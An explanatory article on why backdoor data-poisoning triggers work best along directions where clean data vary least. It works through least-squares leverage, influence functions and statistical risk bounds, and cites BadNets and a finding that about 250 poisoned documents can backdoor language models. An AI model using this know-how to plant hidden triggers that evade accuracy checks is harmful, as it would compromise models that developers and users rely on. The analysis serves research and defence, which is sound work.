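# Why data poisoning works best in directions where clean data vary little: the theoretical explanations

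## What are poisoned training points and low-variance directions?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker who can add or alter a small share of the training examples can often plant a hidden response in the model, so that a chosen mark on an input, such as a sticker on a road sign, makes the model give the answer the attacker wants. Several mathematical analyses since 2023 show that, among marks of a given size, the most effective one changes the input in a direction in which ordinary data hardly vary.

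### Training on examples, some of them poisoned

In supervised learning, a developer collects inputs x, such as images written as lists of pixel values, and attaches a label y to each. A loss function measures how far a model's answer is from the label, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible.

The theory is most complete for the simplest model, the linear classifier, which multiplies each input coordinate by its own weight and adds up the results. With the weights collected in a vector θ, the score of an input x is θᵀx. If the label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the classifier predicts +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. The product of label and score, yθᵀx, is the margin, and it is positive exactly when the classifier is right. Least-squares fitting minimizes the squared loss, ½(1 − margin)², and logistic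 regression minimizes the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)). Developers commonly add a ridge penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², to either loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The penalty shrinks the weights towards zero, and a larger λ shrinks them more.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls a subset of the training data, by inserting or modifying samples. The theory discussed here mostly gives the attacker no other power. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker can corrupt data but cannot touch the training process. *SCR* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned images, similarly assumes a malicious contributor who alters some of the images they supply, and the labels where the attack needs it, but has no control over the model.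 Such attacks are possible because collecting and labelling data is slow and expensive, so many organisations take data from outside sources they cannot vouch for (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022, *Wild Patterns Reloaded*).

The poisoning fraction, φ, is the share of the training set that the attacker poisons. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), most earlier work keeps it at 5% or lower, on the reasoning that an outsider can reach only a small part of the data and has to avoid notice. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) estimates that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public web-scale image dataset, costs about $60. For language models, the fraction may be the wrong measure. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion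 parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text and found that a backdoor took roughly the same number of malicious documents throughout, which the survey gives as 250. Those documents made up a share of the largest corpus about forty times smaller than their share of the smallest.

### Backdoors and indiscriminate poisoning

In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker aims to raise the model's error on ordinary test data for all users. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) examines how an attacker who controls 1% of the training data might cause a 10% increase in test error. A successful attack of this kind is hard to miss because it affects the accuracy figures that developers already monitor.

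A backdoor attack leaves those figures alone. The attacker adds a fixed pattern, the trigger, to some training inputs and gives them a label of their choice. If the attack works, the model behaves normally on clean inputs and gives the attacker's label whenever the trigger is present. The price is a second intervention: somebody has to put the trigger on the input at test time as well. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data. (There is a third kind, targeted poisoning, which aims at particular test examples and uses no trigger. It plays no part in what follows.)

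The historical example of a trigger comes from *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and added copies of some training images with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a false label. They tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false label. On clean images, the poisoned network's error was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained one. On images with the bright pixel, it failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. It was enough for 10% of the training images to be poisoned. The same method also worked on road signs, where a sticker the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) made the system read more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real Post-it on a real stop sign near their office, and the network labelled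 a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

BadNets has two limitations as evidence. First, its attacker runs the whole training job on a customer's behalf, which gives them more power than someone who only contributes data. In some runs, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size or the batch size before training would converge. Later researchers, including Wang and colleagues, use the same kind of corner patch with an attacker who controls only the data. Second, Gu and colleagues checked that the corner was always dark in clean images, so that no clean digit would set off the backdoor, but they did not compare it with a busier part of the picture. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger in an empty spot works, but not that it works better than one elsewhere.

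### The attack in symbols

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) models the attack in a form simple enough to solve. Half of the clean points have the label +1 and scatter around a mean μ, and the other half have the label −1 and scatter around −μ. The scatter is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and has the same shape in both classes. The attacker picks a fraction φ of the whole training set, all from the −1 class, adds a trigger αv to each input and changes the label to +1. Here v is the trigger's direction, a vector of length 1, and α is its strength. For an image, v would be a pattern of pixel changes and α would be the size of those changes.

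At test time the attacker adds α_test·v, where α_test can differ from α. For example, a sticker on a real sign is limited in size, but the attacker can edit a larger one into the training images.

A linear classifier's response to all this comes down to a few numbers. The benign alignment h_μ = μᵀθ is the average score of a clean +1 point, and −h_μ is that of a clean −1 point. The trigger alignment h_v = vᵀθ is the amount by which one unit of trigger raises any score. A −1 point with the trigger on it therefore scores α_test·h_v − h_μ on average. The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label, is then

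Φ((α_test·h_v − h_μ)/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores within a class and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. To take invented values, let h_μ = 1, h_v = 0.5 and σ = 0.8. Without any trigger, 11% of −1 points end up on the wrong side through ordinary error. A trigger of strength 1 lifts that to 27%, and one of strength 4 to 89%. If poisoning could double h_v and leave the rest alone, a trigger of strength 2 would do as well as one of strength 4 did before. That is why so much of the theory is about what makes h_v large.

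Other papers use different setups or definitions. For example, in Wang and colleagues' setup, the attacker draws poisoned points from both classes. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, measure the poisoned fraction within one class, so their fraction is 2φ.

### A cloud with a long axis and a short one

To measure how much the clean data vary along a direction v, we subtract the class mean from each clean point and take the component of the result along v. The variance of this component over the clean data is s_v², and s_v is the standard deviation along v. The clean covariance matrix C gives the variance for every direction through the formula s_v² = vᵀCv.

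A cloud of points in the plane might have variance 4 along the horizontal axis, variance 0.04 along the vertical axis, and no correlation between the two. Its covariance matrix C then has 4 and 0.04 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The standard deviations are 2 and 0.2, so the cloud is ten times as long as it is thick. If a point at the center moves horizontally by 1, it moves half a standard deviation and is still among the other points. If it moves vertically by 1, it moves five standard deviations. In a Gaussian cloud, fewer than one point in a million lies that far from the long axis, so the moved point is isolated from the rest.

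Subtracting each class's mean first changes the measured variance. If two such cigars are centered at +3 and −3 on the horizontal axis, the pooled data have a horizontal variance of 13, not 4. The extra 9 comes from the gap between the classes, which the classifier should pick up.

Real data seldom line up with their coordinates like this. If the cigar is turned by 45 degrees, its two coordinates could represent the brightness of neighbouring pixels that tend to light up together. Each pixel now has variance 2.02, and their covariance (the average product of their deviations from the mean) is 1.98. Neither pixel looks unusual on its own, but the difference between them varies little, and the variance along the direction (1, −1)/√2 is still 0.04.

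These tilted axes are the eigenvectors of C. An eigenvector is a direction v that C stretches without turning, so Cv = s_v²v. The stretching factor s_v², called the eigenvalue, is the variance in that direction. No direction has less variance than the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. A low-variance direction is one in which s_v² is small compared with other directions. If s_v² is zero, the direction is unused. The dark corner in BadNets is an example, because a pixel with the same value in every clean image has no variance.

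Whitening divides the coordinate along each eigenvector by the standard deviation there, so that the variance is one in every direction and the cigar becomes a round cloud. This form of whitening needs some variance in every direction, because otherwise it would divide by zero. The length of a trigger after whitening, α√(vᵀC⁻¹v), is its length in standard deviations, or Mahalanobis length, which Seddik and Seddik describe as size in units of the within-class noise. Along an eigenvector it is α/s_v. In slanting directions, the thin axis contributes most of this length. For example, brightening only one of the two neighbouring pixels by 1 gives a step with a component of 0.71 along each axis of the cigar. After whitening, the step is 3.55 standard deviations long, nearly all of it from the thin axis, even though it is smaller than the pixel's own standard deviation of 1.42.

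### The claim

For a trigger αv of fixed Euclidean length α, the backdoor works best when v is the eigenvector of C with the smallest eigenvalue. For the flat cigar, this means pushing points straight up or down. Very roughly, this is because the clean data do little to constrain the fitted weights in that direction.

Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for Gaussian classes with a common covariance. They conclude that, for any fixed φ, the attacker minimises the poisoned model's expected loss on both clean and triggered inputs by choosing the smallest-variance eigenvector. Flynn and colleagues study least squares with a ridge penalty. They show that the trigger alignment h_v is largest along that eigenvector at every fixed α, provided that the trigger is close to orthogonal to the class mean μ and to the vectors that C produces from it. Their theorem is a little narrower than the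 claim, because h_v is only one of the quantities in the formula for the success rate. Seddik and Seddik ask how strong a trigger must be to reach a given success rate. For a trigger that does not overlap with the class signal after whitening, the required strength is proportional to 1/√(vᵀC⁻¹v). Along an eigenvector this expression equals s_v, so a direction with a tenth of the standard deviation needs a trigger only a tenth as strong. In their commentary they write the opposite, that weaker triggers suffice in high-variance directions, but this looks like a slip because it contradicts their formula.

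The claim that poisoning works best in low-variance directions assumes that the attacker wants to plant a backdoor. This attacker can add the trigger to inputs at test time, and so exploit a change in the model that ordinary inputs would rarely reveal. An attacker who wants to raise the error on ordinary inputs doesn't control those inputs at test time, and the claim does not imply that the same direction would suit this goal.

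The comparison also depends on how we measure a trigger's size. At equal Euclidean length, the vertical trigger is five standard deviations long and the horizontal one is half of one. An attacker limited to a fixed number of standard deviations, or to a maximum change in any single pixel, would face a different comparison. Wang and colleagues leave measures other than Euclidean length to future work.

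## Why does a fitted model shift most easily where the data vary least?

If the clean inputs hardly vary along a direction v, changing the model's weight along v hardly changes its scores on clean data. The change therefore adds little clean loss, and a small amount of poison is enough to cause it. For least squares, a few lines of algebra give an exact formula for this effect.

### Adding one point to a least-squares fit

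Put the n clean inputs into the rows of a matrix X and their labels into a vector y. With labels of ±1, the squared loss ½(1 − margin)² equals ½(label − score)². The clean loss plus the ridge penalty is smallest where its gradient is zero, which gives the equation

Aθ = Xᵀy, with A = XᵀX + λI.

The loss here is a sum over the points rather than an average, so λ is on the scale of a sum of squares.

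The matrix A also determines how much the loss rises when the weights leave the optimum. Moving them from the optimum by t along a unit vector v raises the loss by exactly ½t²S_v, where S_v = vᵀAv is the clean sum of squares along v plus λ. If v is at right angles to the class mean μ, S_v equals n·s_v² + λ. Otherwise, S_v also includes n(vᵀμ)², so the gap between the classes makes the loss rise faster along μ.

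Now add a point x. Its residual r is its label minus the score that the clean fit gives it. The new weights θ + Δ have to satisfy (A + xxᵀ)(θ + Δ) = Xᵀy + x·(label of x). If we subtract (A + xxᵀ)θ from both sides, what remains is

(A + xxᵀ)Δ = xr.

The Sherman–Morrison identity gives the inverse of a matrix after the addition of a term like xxᵀ. In this case it comes down to one line, (A + xxᵀ)A⁻¹x = x(1 + xᵀA⁻¹x), and so

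Δ = A⁻¹x r / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x).

The A⁻¹ in the numerator is large in directions where A is small, which are the directions where the clean data vary little. The denominator accounts for the residual shrinking as the weights move, from r before the refit to r/(1 + xᵀA⁻¹x) after it.

Take 100 clean points from the flat cigar, with variance 4 along the horizontal axis and 0.04 along the vertical one, centered at the origin. Without a ridge penalty, the sums of squares are 400 and 4. Add one point of length 1 with a residual of 1. On the horizontal axis it moves the weight by 1/401, or about 0.0025. On the vertical axis it moves the weight by 1/5, or 0.2, which is eighty times as far. A ridge term of 4 cuts the vertical shift to 1/9, or about 0.11, and hardly affects the horizontal one. (Two points of equal length in standard deviations would, without the ridge, lose the same share of their residuals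 on both axes.)

The result also holds for directions other than the two axes. Adding one point αv in any direction v raises the trigger alignment h_v by αra/(1 + α²a), where a = vᵀA⁻¹v. For a fixed length α and a fixed positive residual r, this increase grows with a, so both are largest when v is the eigenvector of A with the smallest eigenvalue.

### Adding many copies

Suppose the attacker adds m copies of αv, where v is an eigenvector of A. Each copy adds α²vvᵀ to the matrix and αrv to the right-hand side, so the weights move along v only, by

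mαr / (S_v + mα²).

While mα² is small compared with S_v, the shift is about mαr/S_v, so it is proportional to the number of copies, m, and inversely proportional to S_v. As m grows, the shift approaches r/α, at which the model would fit the poisoned label exactly. It reaches half that value when m = S_v/α², which in the example takes 4 copies on the vertical axis and 400 on the horizontal one.

The advantage of the thin axis therefore shrinks as the attacker adds more poison. With 100 copies, as many as there are clean points, the shifts are 0.96 along the thin axis and 0.2 along the other, so the advantage falls from eightyfold to about fivefold. It disappears as the number of copies grows without limit.

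As the trigger gets longer, the shift in the weight first grows and then shrinks. One vertical point of length 1 shifts the weight by 0.2, one of length 2 by 0.25, and one of length 10 by less than 0.1. The shift eventually shrinks because, with a longer trigger, a smaller weight gives the same score. But the trigger's effect on the score, which is its length times the shift, keeps rising, from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.96.

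### How much clean inputs change

A backdoor must also leave the model's answers on clean inputs unchanged. If the weight along v moves by t, a trigger of length 1 along v raises a score by t. A clean input's score changes by t times its own component along v, with a root-mean-square change of |t|·s_v when v is at right angles to the class mean. The ratio of the trigger's effect to this typical change is 1/s_v, whatever the size of t. It is 0.5 on the horizontal axis and 5 on the vertical axis.

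This is a second advantage of the vertical attack, besides the larger shift, and using more poison on the horizontal axis does not remove it. An attacker needs 100 poison points to get a shift of 0.2 on the horizontal axis, compared with one on the vertical axis. The horizontal attack still changes clean scores by 0.4 in root-mean-square, compared with 0.04 for the vertical attack.

A classifier with h_μ = 1 and σ = 0.8, as in the earlier example, gets 10.6% of clean inputs wrong. Suppose poisoning adds a weight of 0.5 along an eigenvector of C where the classifier had no weight before, and leaves the other weights unchanged. If that eigenvector is the thin axis, the variance of the scores rises from 0.64 to 0.65 and the error to 10.7%. If it is the long axis, the variance rises to 1.64 and the error to 21.7%, an increase a developer would be very unlikely to miss.

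Even when the trigger does not lie along an axis of the cloud, least squares shifts the weights mostly along the thin axis. In the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels, where the cigar is turned by 45 degrees, adding one point that brightens only the first pixel raises the weight on that pixel by 0.112 and lowers the weight on its neighbour by 0.110. These changes nearly cancel on clean images, where the two pixels brighten and darken together, but not on the trigger, where only the first pixel is brighter.

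Of all the weight changes that raise the trigger's score by a given amount, the one proportional to C⁻¹v disturbs clean scores least. When the cloud is centered at the origin and there is no ridge penalty, A = nC, so the added point moves the weights in exactly this direction. The ratio 1/s_v is then the length of a unit trigger measured in standard deviations, which is 3.55 for the single bright pixel.

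### Leverage

Statisticians studied these quantities in the 1970s for a different purpose. *Linear Regression Diagnostics* (Welsch and Kuh, 1977) offered tools for finding data points with high leverage or influence, and for seeing how such points differ from the pattern of the majority. The leverage of a training point x is xᵀA⁻¹x, where A now includes the point itself. These leverages are the diagonal entries of XA⁻¹Xᵀ, the matrix studied in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA* (Hoaglin and Welsch, 1978). It is called the hat matrix because it turns the labels y into the fitted values ŷ, or "y-hat".

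A point's leverage is how much its fitted value rises when its label rises by 1. Without a ridge penalty, each leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages add up to the number of weights. The example has two weights and 101 points, so the average leverage is about 0.02. The vertical point has a leverage of 0.2, about ten times the average, and the horizontal point has 0.0025.

Leverage depends only on the inputs. A point with high leverage does not shift the model if its label agrees with the clean fit, because its residual r is then 0. In a backdoor attack, a poisoned point gets its leverage from the trigger and its residual from the false label.

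Course notes from Dalhousie University show that m identical points each have a leverage of at most 1/m, so a check that looks at one point at a time can miss an influential group. For example, 20 identical points on the vertical axis each have a leverage of only 0.04, but together they reduce the poisoned residual by 83%.

### Influence functions

Most other losses have no such exact formula, but a similar argument works for small changes. It uses influence functions, a technique from robust statistics that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied to modern machine learning. They give an extra point z a small weight ε in the training loss and work out how far the optimum moves. Write R for the average training loss, including any ridge penalty, and L for the loss on z. At the new optimum the total gradient is zero:

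∇R(θ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ + Δ) = 0.

At the old optimum, ∇R(θ) = 0. Expanding around it and keeping only terms of order ε gives

Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ),

where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of R. Adding one point to n corresponds to ε = 1/n. For least squares, H is A/n and the gradient is −rx, so the estimate is A⁻¹xr. This is the exact formula without its denominator.

In logistic regression, let p be the probability that the model gives to a point's own label. The point's gradient has length (1 − p)‖x‖, so 1 − p takes the place of the residual. Each clean point contributes to the Hessian with weight p(1 − p). This weight is 0.25 at the decision boundary and near zero for inputs far on the correct side, so the variance of inputs near the boundary matters most. Koh and Liang interpret the inverse Hessian as a measure of the other training points' resistance. They explain that a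 point has more influence when its gradient points in "a direction of little variation", because moving the parameters that way adds little loss on the other points.

"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" tests whether the inverse Hessian matters in influence estimates, using a logistic regression that separates 1s from 7s in MNIST. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image appears to help the prediction, although many of them actually harm it.

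Another of their experiments contains a natural low-variance direction. They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. They had deliberately removed all but four of the children from the training data, and three of those four had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these, picked at random, each of the four training children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. The variable that marks a patient as a child is zero for all but these four training patients, so its standard deviation is only about 0.014. Its weight did not stand out, though, as 14 of the 127 features had larger weights.

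Koh and Liang also ran an attack that depends on the same mechanism, though it was targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor. They retrained only the last layer of an image network on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, and used influence functions to find invisible changes to training images. Changing one training image flipped the prediction on 57% of the 591 test images that the model had got right, and changing ten flipped all but one. According to Koh and Liang, the attack moves the training image in a direction of low variance, and the model then overfits in that direction. They observed where the optimized attack went but did not run a controlled comparison of directions. They expected the attack to get harder with more training data, which fits the formula, since S_v grows with n.

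### Where the first-order estimate fails

Influence functions estimate the shift by holding the poisoned point's gradient fixed as the weights move. In least squares, this means treating the residual as r even after the model has fitted part of it. In the example, one vertical point gives an estimate of 0.25 against a true shift of 0.2, and 100 copies give an estimate of 25 against a true shift of 0.96. On the horizontal axis, 100 copies give an estimate of 0.25 against a true shift of 0.2. So the estimate becomes inaccurate with less poison in low-variance directions, where even a small amount is large compared with S_v, and it overstates the advantage of poisoning in those directions.

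Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested the estimate for removing points rather than adding them. On five datasets, they removed groups of between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. The estimates ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually understated the size of the effect. Koh, Ang and colleagues note that the estimates tend to be too high when points are added.

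A single Newton step is more accurate, because it updates the Hessian for the changed training set. For squared loss it is exact. For the removal of m copies of one point x in logistic regression, Koh and colleagues prove that it equals the influence estimate divided by

1 − m·p(1 − p)·xᵀH⁻¹x,

where H is now the Hessian of the summed loss. They point out that the correction is large when few of the remaining points lie in the direction of the removed ones. For mixed groups there is no such simple rule. On synthetic data they found groups for which the influence estimate and the Newton step even had opposite signs.

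In high dimensions, removing a single point can be enough to make the influence estimate inaccurate. The leverages add up to the number of weights, so when there are nearly as many weights as points, the average leverage is close to 1. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) divide the usual estimate of each point's influence by one minus the point's leverage. They tested this by adding mislabelled images, such as a car labelled "truck", to the training set of a logistic regression. The usual estimate understated the effect of removing such an image, and the rescaled estimate was much closer. On another image dataset, the two estimates agreed when the ridge penalty was strong.

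Their later paper, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), proves how fast the errors grow for logistic regression with Gaussian inputs. When k random points are removed from a training set of n points with d features, and k and d are both far below √n, the Newton step's average error is of order kd/n², up to logarithmic factors. The gap between the Newton step and the influence estimate is larger than this error by a factor of about √(d/k) + √(k/d), which is roughly ten when there are 100 times as many features as removed points. The theorem assumes inputs with the same variance in every direction, so it does not show how much worse the influence estimate gets in directions where the data vary little.

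Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, doubt that expansions that assume a small change in the weights suit backdoors, because even in linear regression that change can become arbitrarily large. In the formula for m copies, the shift at the most effective length is r√m/(2√S_v), which grows without limit as S_v goes to zero.

### The residual

The comparison between the two axes also gave both points the same residual. This is reasonable for a backdoor if the clean weights have no component along the trigger. In every such direction, a typical −1 input still scores about −1 after the trigger is added, and its new label is +1, so the residual is about 2. If the clean weights already have a positive component along the trigger, the residual is smaller by αh_v. Apart from the trigger, a real poisoned input looks like an ordinary −1 input with the wrong label, so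 it also pushes the weights against the class signal.

An attacker who can use any number as a label can make the residual as large as they like. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) shows that with no restriction on inputs or labels, any positive share of poison can make least squares produce any chosen weights, even with regularization. If labels must be ±1, the attacker can't make the residual arbitrarily large through the label alone.

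For logistic regression, Lu and colleagues find a threshold for how many poisoned points an attacker needs, even when the poisoned inputs can be anything. At the attacker's target weights θ, a poisoned point's push along θ is margin/(1 + e^margin), which never exceeds about 0.28. The poison must cancel the average clean gradient g, so when θᵀg is positive, the attacker needs at least θᵀg/0.28 poisoned points per clean point.

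This threshold also depends on the direction. Suppose the attacker wants to add a small weight t along an eigenvector of the clean Hessian with eigenvalue λ, and the clean weights have no component in that direction. Then θᵀg is at most about t²λ, so the threshold is at most about t²λ/0.28. This upper bound is lowest along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, where the clean inputs, weighted by p(1 − p), vary least. The threshold can fall below the bound by different amounts in different directions, so a direction with a lower bound doesn't necessarily have a lower threshold.

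## Why does it help the attacker when triggered and clean data do not overlap?

The leverage formula holds for linear models. A more flexible model can predict differently in different regions of the input space, so the location of the triggered inputs matters. The model can predict the attacker's label in a region without clean inputs and leave its predictions elsewhere unchanged. But if the triggered inputs are among clean inputs of another class, the training data contain conflicting labels for similar inputs, and no model can fit both. Wang and colleagues formalize this idea in theorems that make no assumption about the form of the model.

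### The best prediction on poisoned data

Wang and colleagues number the classes 0 and 1, and the attacker's label is 0. Each training example has probability φ of being poisoned. If it is, the attacker adds αv to the input and sets the label to 0, whatever the true class. The model has to estimate f(x), the probability that a clean input at x belongs to class 1. (This is the 2024 conference version. The Wang and colleagues preprint of October 2023 has the same set-up, definitions and assumptions. The conference version adds that the method extends to attacks that leave the labels alone.)

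Write p(x) for the density of clean inputs at x, and q(x) = p(x − αv) for the density of triggered ones. Of the training inputs at x, the poisoned share is

w(x) = φq(x) / ((1 − φ)p(x) + φq(x)).

All the poisoned examples have the label 0, so the best estimate on the poisoned data is f(x)(1 − w(x)) instead of f(x), where w(x) is the probability that a training example with input x is poisoned. The attacker wants w to be near 0 on clean inputs and near 1 on triggered ones.

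In this example, the clean data again form a flat cigar with its long axis horizontal, and the two classes differ only in a third direction. φ is 0.2 and the trigger's length is 1. With a horizontal trigger, w is 0.18 at the center of the clean data and 0.22 at the center of the triggered data. The two centers are nearly indistinguishable, and a typical triggered input keeps 78% of its original class 1 probability. With a vertical trigger, w is less than one in a million at the clean center and above 0.9999 at the triggered center.

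The harm to clean predictions is the average of f·w over clean inputs, and the backdoor's shortfall is the average of f·(1 − w) over triggered inputs. In their proof, Wang and colleagues show that the shortfall is (1 − φ)/φ times the harm. This factor is 4 when φ is 20% and 99 when φ is 1%. For an ideal learner, a direction that reduces one kind of error therefore reduces the other in proportion, so the attacker trades stealth against success only when choosing φ, not when choosing a direction.

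### What counts as a successful attack

The definition of success uses the statistical risk, which is the loss between the model's estimate and the best possible one, averaged over test inputs and random training sets. The best estimate is f(x) on clean inputs and 0 on triggered inputs. The risk excludes mistakes that no model could avoid, such as those on inputs where the classes overlap, so it can shrink to zero as the number of training examples n grows.

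Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if the poisoned model's risk on clean inputs and its risk on triggered inputs are both at most a constant times a cleanly trained model's risk on clean inputs. The constant can be any number, but it must not grow with n.

### An upper bound from the tails

For squared loss, their Theorem 1 gives

risk on clean inputs ≤ (R + 2H)/(1 − φ),

risk on triggered inputs ≤ (R + 2H)/φ.

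R is the poisoned model's risk on the distribution it was trained on, a mixture of clean and triggered inputs. It measures how far the model is from the best estimate, f(1 − w). Triggered inputs make up a share φ of the mixture, so their average error is at most R/φ, even if all of the error falls on them.

H is the probability that a clean input's component along the trigger direction v lies at least α/4 from its class mean, taken for the class where this probability is larger. Other loss functions change the factor 2 and may raise H to a power.

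If the tails of class 1 along v are thin, few clean class 1 inputs lie more than α/2 from the class mean in that direction. A triggered class 1 input lies within α/2 of the mean only if it was more than α/2 away before the trigger was added, so it also comes from the tails. The overlap between clean and triggered class 1 inputs is therefore no larger than these tails.

Class 0 inputs complicate this because they start from a different mean. If the trigger points from class 0 towards class 1, it can move typical class 0 inputs into the middle of class 1 while they are still labelled 0. Theorem 1 rules this out by requiring the trigger to be at least four times as long as the gap between the class means along v. The triggered class 0 inputs then overshoot class 1, and any that land in the slab must have started at least α/4 from their own mean.

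A trigger of any length meets this condition if it is at right angles to the class difference or points from class 1 towards class 0. The second kind may move class 1 inputs into the middle of class 0, but the clean data there already have the label 0, so the labels do not conflict.

### A lower bound from the density

Theorem 2 shows that overlap does unavoidable damage. For squared loss,

risk on clean inputs ≥ C₁φ²G² − C₂√R,

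risk on triggered inputs ≥ C₁(1 − φ)²G² − C₂√R,

where C₁ and C₂ are positive constants that depend on the clean distribution. G is the lowest density of clean class 1 inputs in a small ball around the point m₁ − αv, where m₁ is the mean of class 1. A class 1 input at that point lands on m₁ when the trigger is added. If G is not small, triggered inputs keep landing in the middle of clean class 1. The bounds are informative only when the learner is good enough for √R to be small compared with G².

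H and G both shrink as the trigger gets longer, and for a given length they are smallest where the clean density falls off fastest. Wang and colleagues conclude that longer triggers work better.

### Gaussian data

Theorem 3 applies the bounds to two Gaussian classes with a common covariance C, at a fixed φ. It assumes that the clean model's risk and R both fall in proportion to n^(−γ) for some γ > 0.

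A clean input's component along v has standard deviation s_v, so H is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds α/(4s_v) in absolute value. For a fixed α, H is smallest when s_v is smallest, which happens when v is the eigenvector of C with the smallest eigenvalue.

The required length follows from how fast a normal tail shrinks. The probability of exceeding z in absolute value is at most √(2/π)·e^(−z²/2)/z, and putting in z = α/(4s_v) gives a tail of order e^(−α²/(32s_v²)). The attack succeeds if this is no larger than the clean risk, n^(−γ), up to a constant. Taking logarithms, it is enough that

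α² ≥ 32γ·s_v²·ln n.

Wang and colleagues find from the lower bound that the attack fails if α² stays below about 2γ·s_v²·ln n. The attacker therefore needs a squared trigger length of the order of the smallest variance times ln n. The required length grows with n because a clean model improves with more data and the attack has to match it, but the growth is slow. Going from 10,000 training examples to 100 million doubles ln n and lengthens the trigger by 41%. If the clean data have no variance along v, H is zero for any trigger, so there is no minimum length (their Theorem 4).

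The gap between 2 and 32 comes from the method of proof. For squared loss, we can calculate the overlap directly. Most of it comes from points halfway between the clean and triggered centers, α/2 from each, where both densities are proportional to e^(−α²/(8s_v²)). Setting this equal to n^(−γ) gives α² = 8γ·s_v²·ln n, so the true threshold lies between the two proven ones.

The direct calculation also works for slanting triggers if α/s_v is replaced by the length in standard deviations, α√(vᵀC⁻¹v). H uses only the spread along v, so it can greatly understate the separation. In the earlier example of a single brightened pixel, the step is 0.7 standard deviations long when measured by the spread along v alone, but the clean and triggered clouds are actually 3.55 standard deviations apart. Both measures are largest along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, so they give the same best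 direction.

Theorem 3 states that the smallest eigenvector minimizes both risks, but its proof shows only that it minimizes the overlap terms in the bounds. (The theorem is also worded as minimizing vᵀC⁻¹v, which should be maximized.) R could also depend on the direction. In the cigar example, w rises from near 0 to near 1 between the clean and the triggered data, and its steepest slope is α/(4s_v²). For a trigger of length 1, this is 6.25 on the thin axis and 0.06 on the long one. The steeper function may be harder to estimate from few examples. With enough data, this should matter less than the overlap, which more data can't remove.

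### A simulation with two explanations

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on two-dimensional Gaussian classes centered at −3 and +3 on the horizontal axis, with a variance of 3 horizontally and ½ vertically. They trained on 100 examples with φ = 0.2 and tried triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 at five angles to the class difference, from 0° (pointing from class 0 towards class 1) to 180°. They used kernel smoothing, which predicts a weighted average of the training labels, with more weight on nearby examples. They repeated each run 20 times and measured the error on 1,000 test inputs.

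The errors on clean and triggered inputs both fell as the trigger got longer. The error on triggered inputs depended strongly on the angle and was lowest at 90°. The error on clean inputs depended less on the angle, but it was larger at small angles.

Theorem 3 predicts this, but the 90° trigger has two advantages. It lies along the low-variance axis, and it is at right angles to the class difference, so it doesn't push one class into the other. The experiment doesn't test these advantages separately.

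A calculation can separate the effect of low variance from the effect of the trigger's angle to the class difference. With a trigger of length 3, an ideal classifier that knows all the densities in this set-up would fail to give the attacker's label on about 42% of triggered inputs at 0°, 2% at 90° and 19% at 180°. The gap between 0° and 180° must come from the class difference, because both triggers lie on the same axis and so face the same variance. If the vertical variance is raised to 3, so that each class is a round cloud, the failure rate at 90° rises from 2% to about 22%, slightly worse than at 180°. Being at right angles to the class difference is therefore not enough to make 90° the best angle, and the low variance accounts for most of its advantage.

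The simulation supports the ranking of directions but provides little evidence about the numerical bounds in the theorems. At 0°, Theorem 1 requires a trigger of length 24, far longer than any tested. At 90° the theorem applies, but the overlap part of its bound on triggered inputs is 0.77 for a trigger of length 5 and 2.9 for one of length 3, while squared loss can't exceed 1.

### Clean densities that do not fall off smoothly

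Wang and colleagues assume that the density of each class never rises along any straight line away from its mean. Gaussian and Student-t distributions satisfy this assumption, and they note that it only needs to hold far from the mean. It links low variance to regions with little or no clean data.

If triggered and clean data overlap, a low-variance direction can be a poor choice. Suppose a pixel is off in 99% of clean images and fully on, with value 1, in the other 1%, independently of the rest of the image. Its standard deviation is about 0.1, so a trigger that raises it by 1 is about ten standard deviations long. The trigger still moves images exactly onto the clean images where the pixel is on, whereas Gaussian data would have negligible overlap at that distance. If φ is 1%, clean and poisoned images are equally common there, and the best estimate for a triggered class 1 image is only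 halfway to the attacker's label.

The variable that marked children in Koh and Liang's hospital data has this shape, but so few clean points have the value 1 that even a small number of poisoned points would outnumber them. The effect of overlap depends on how the clean density where the triggered points land compares with the amount of poison, and the variance is only a guide to that.

### A fixed share of poison

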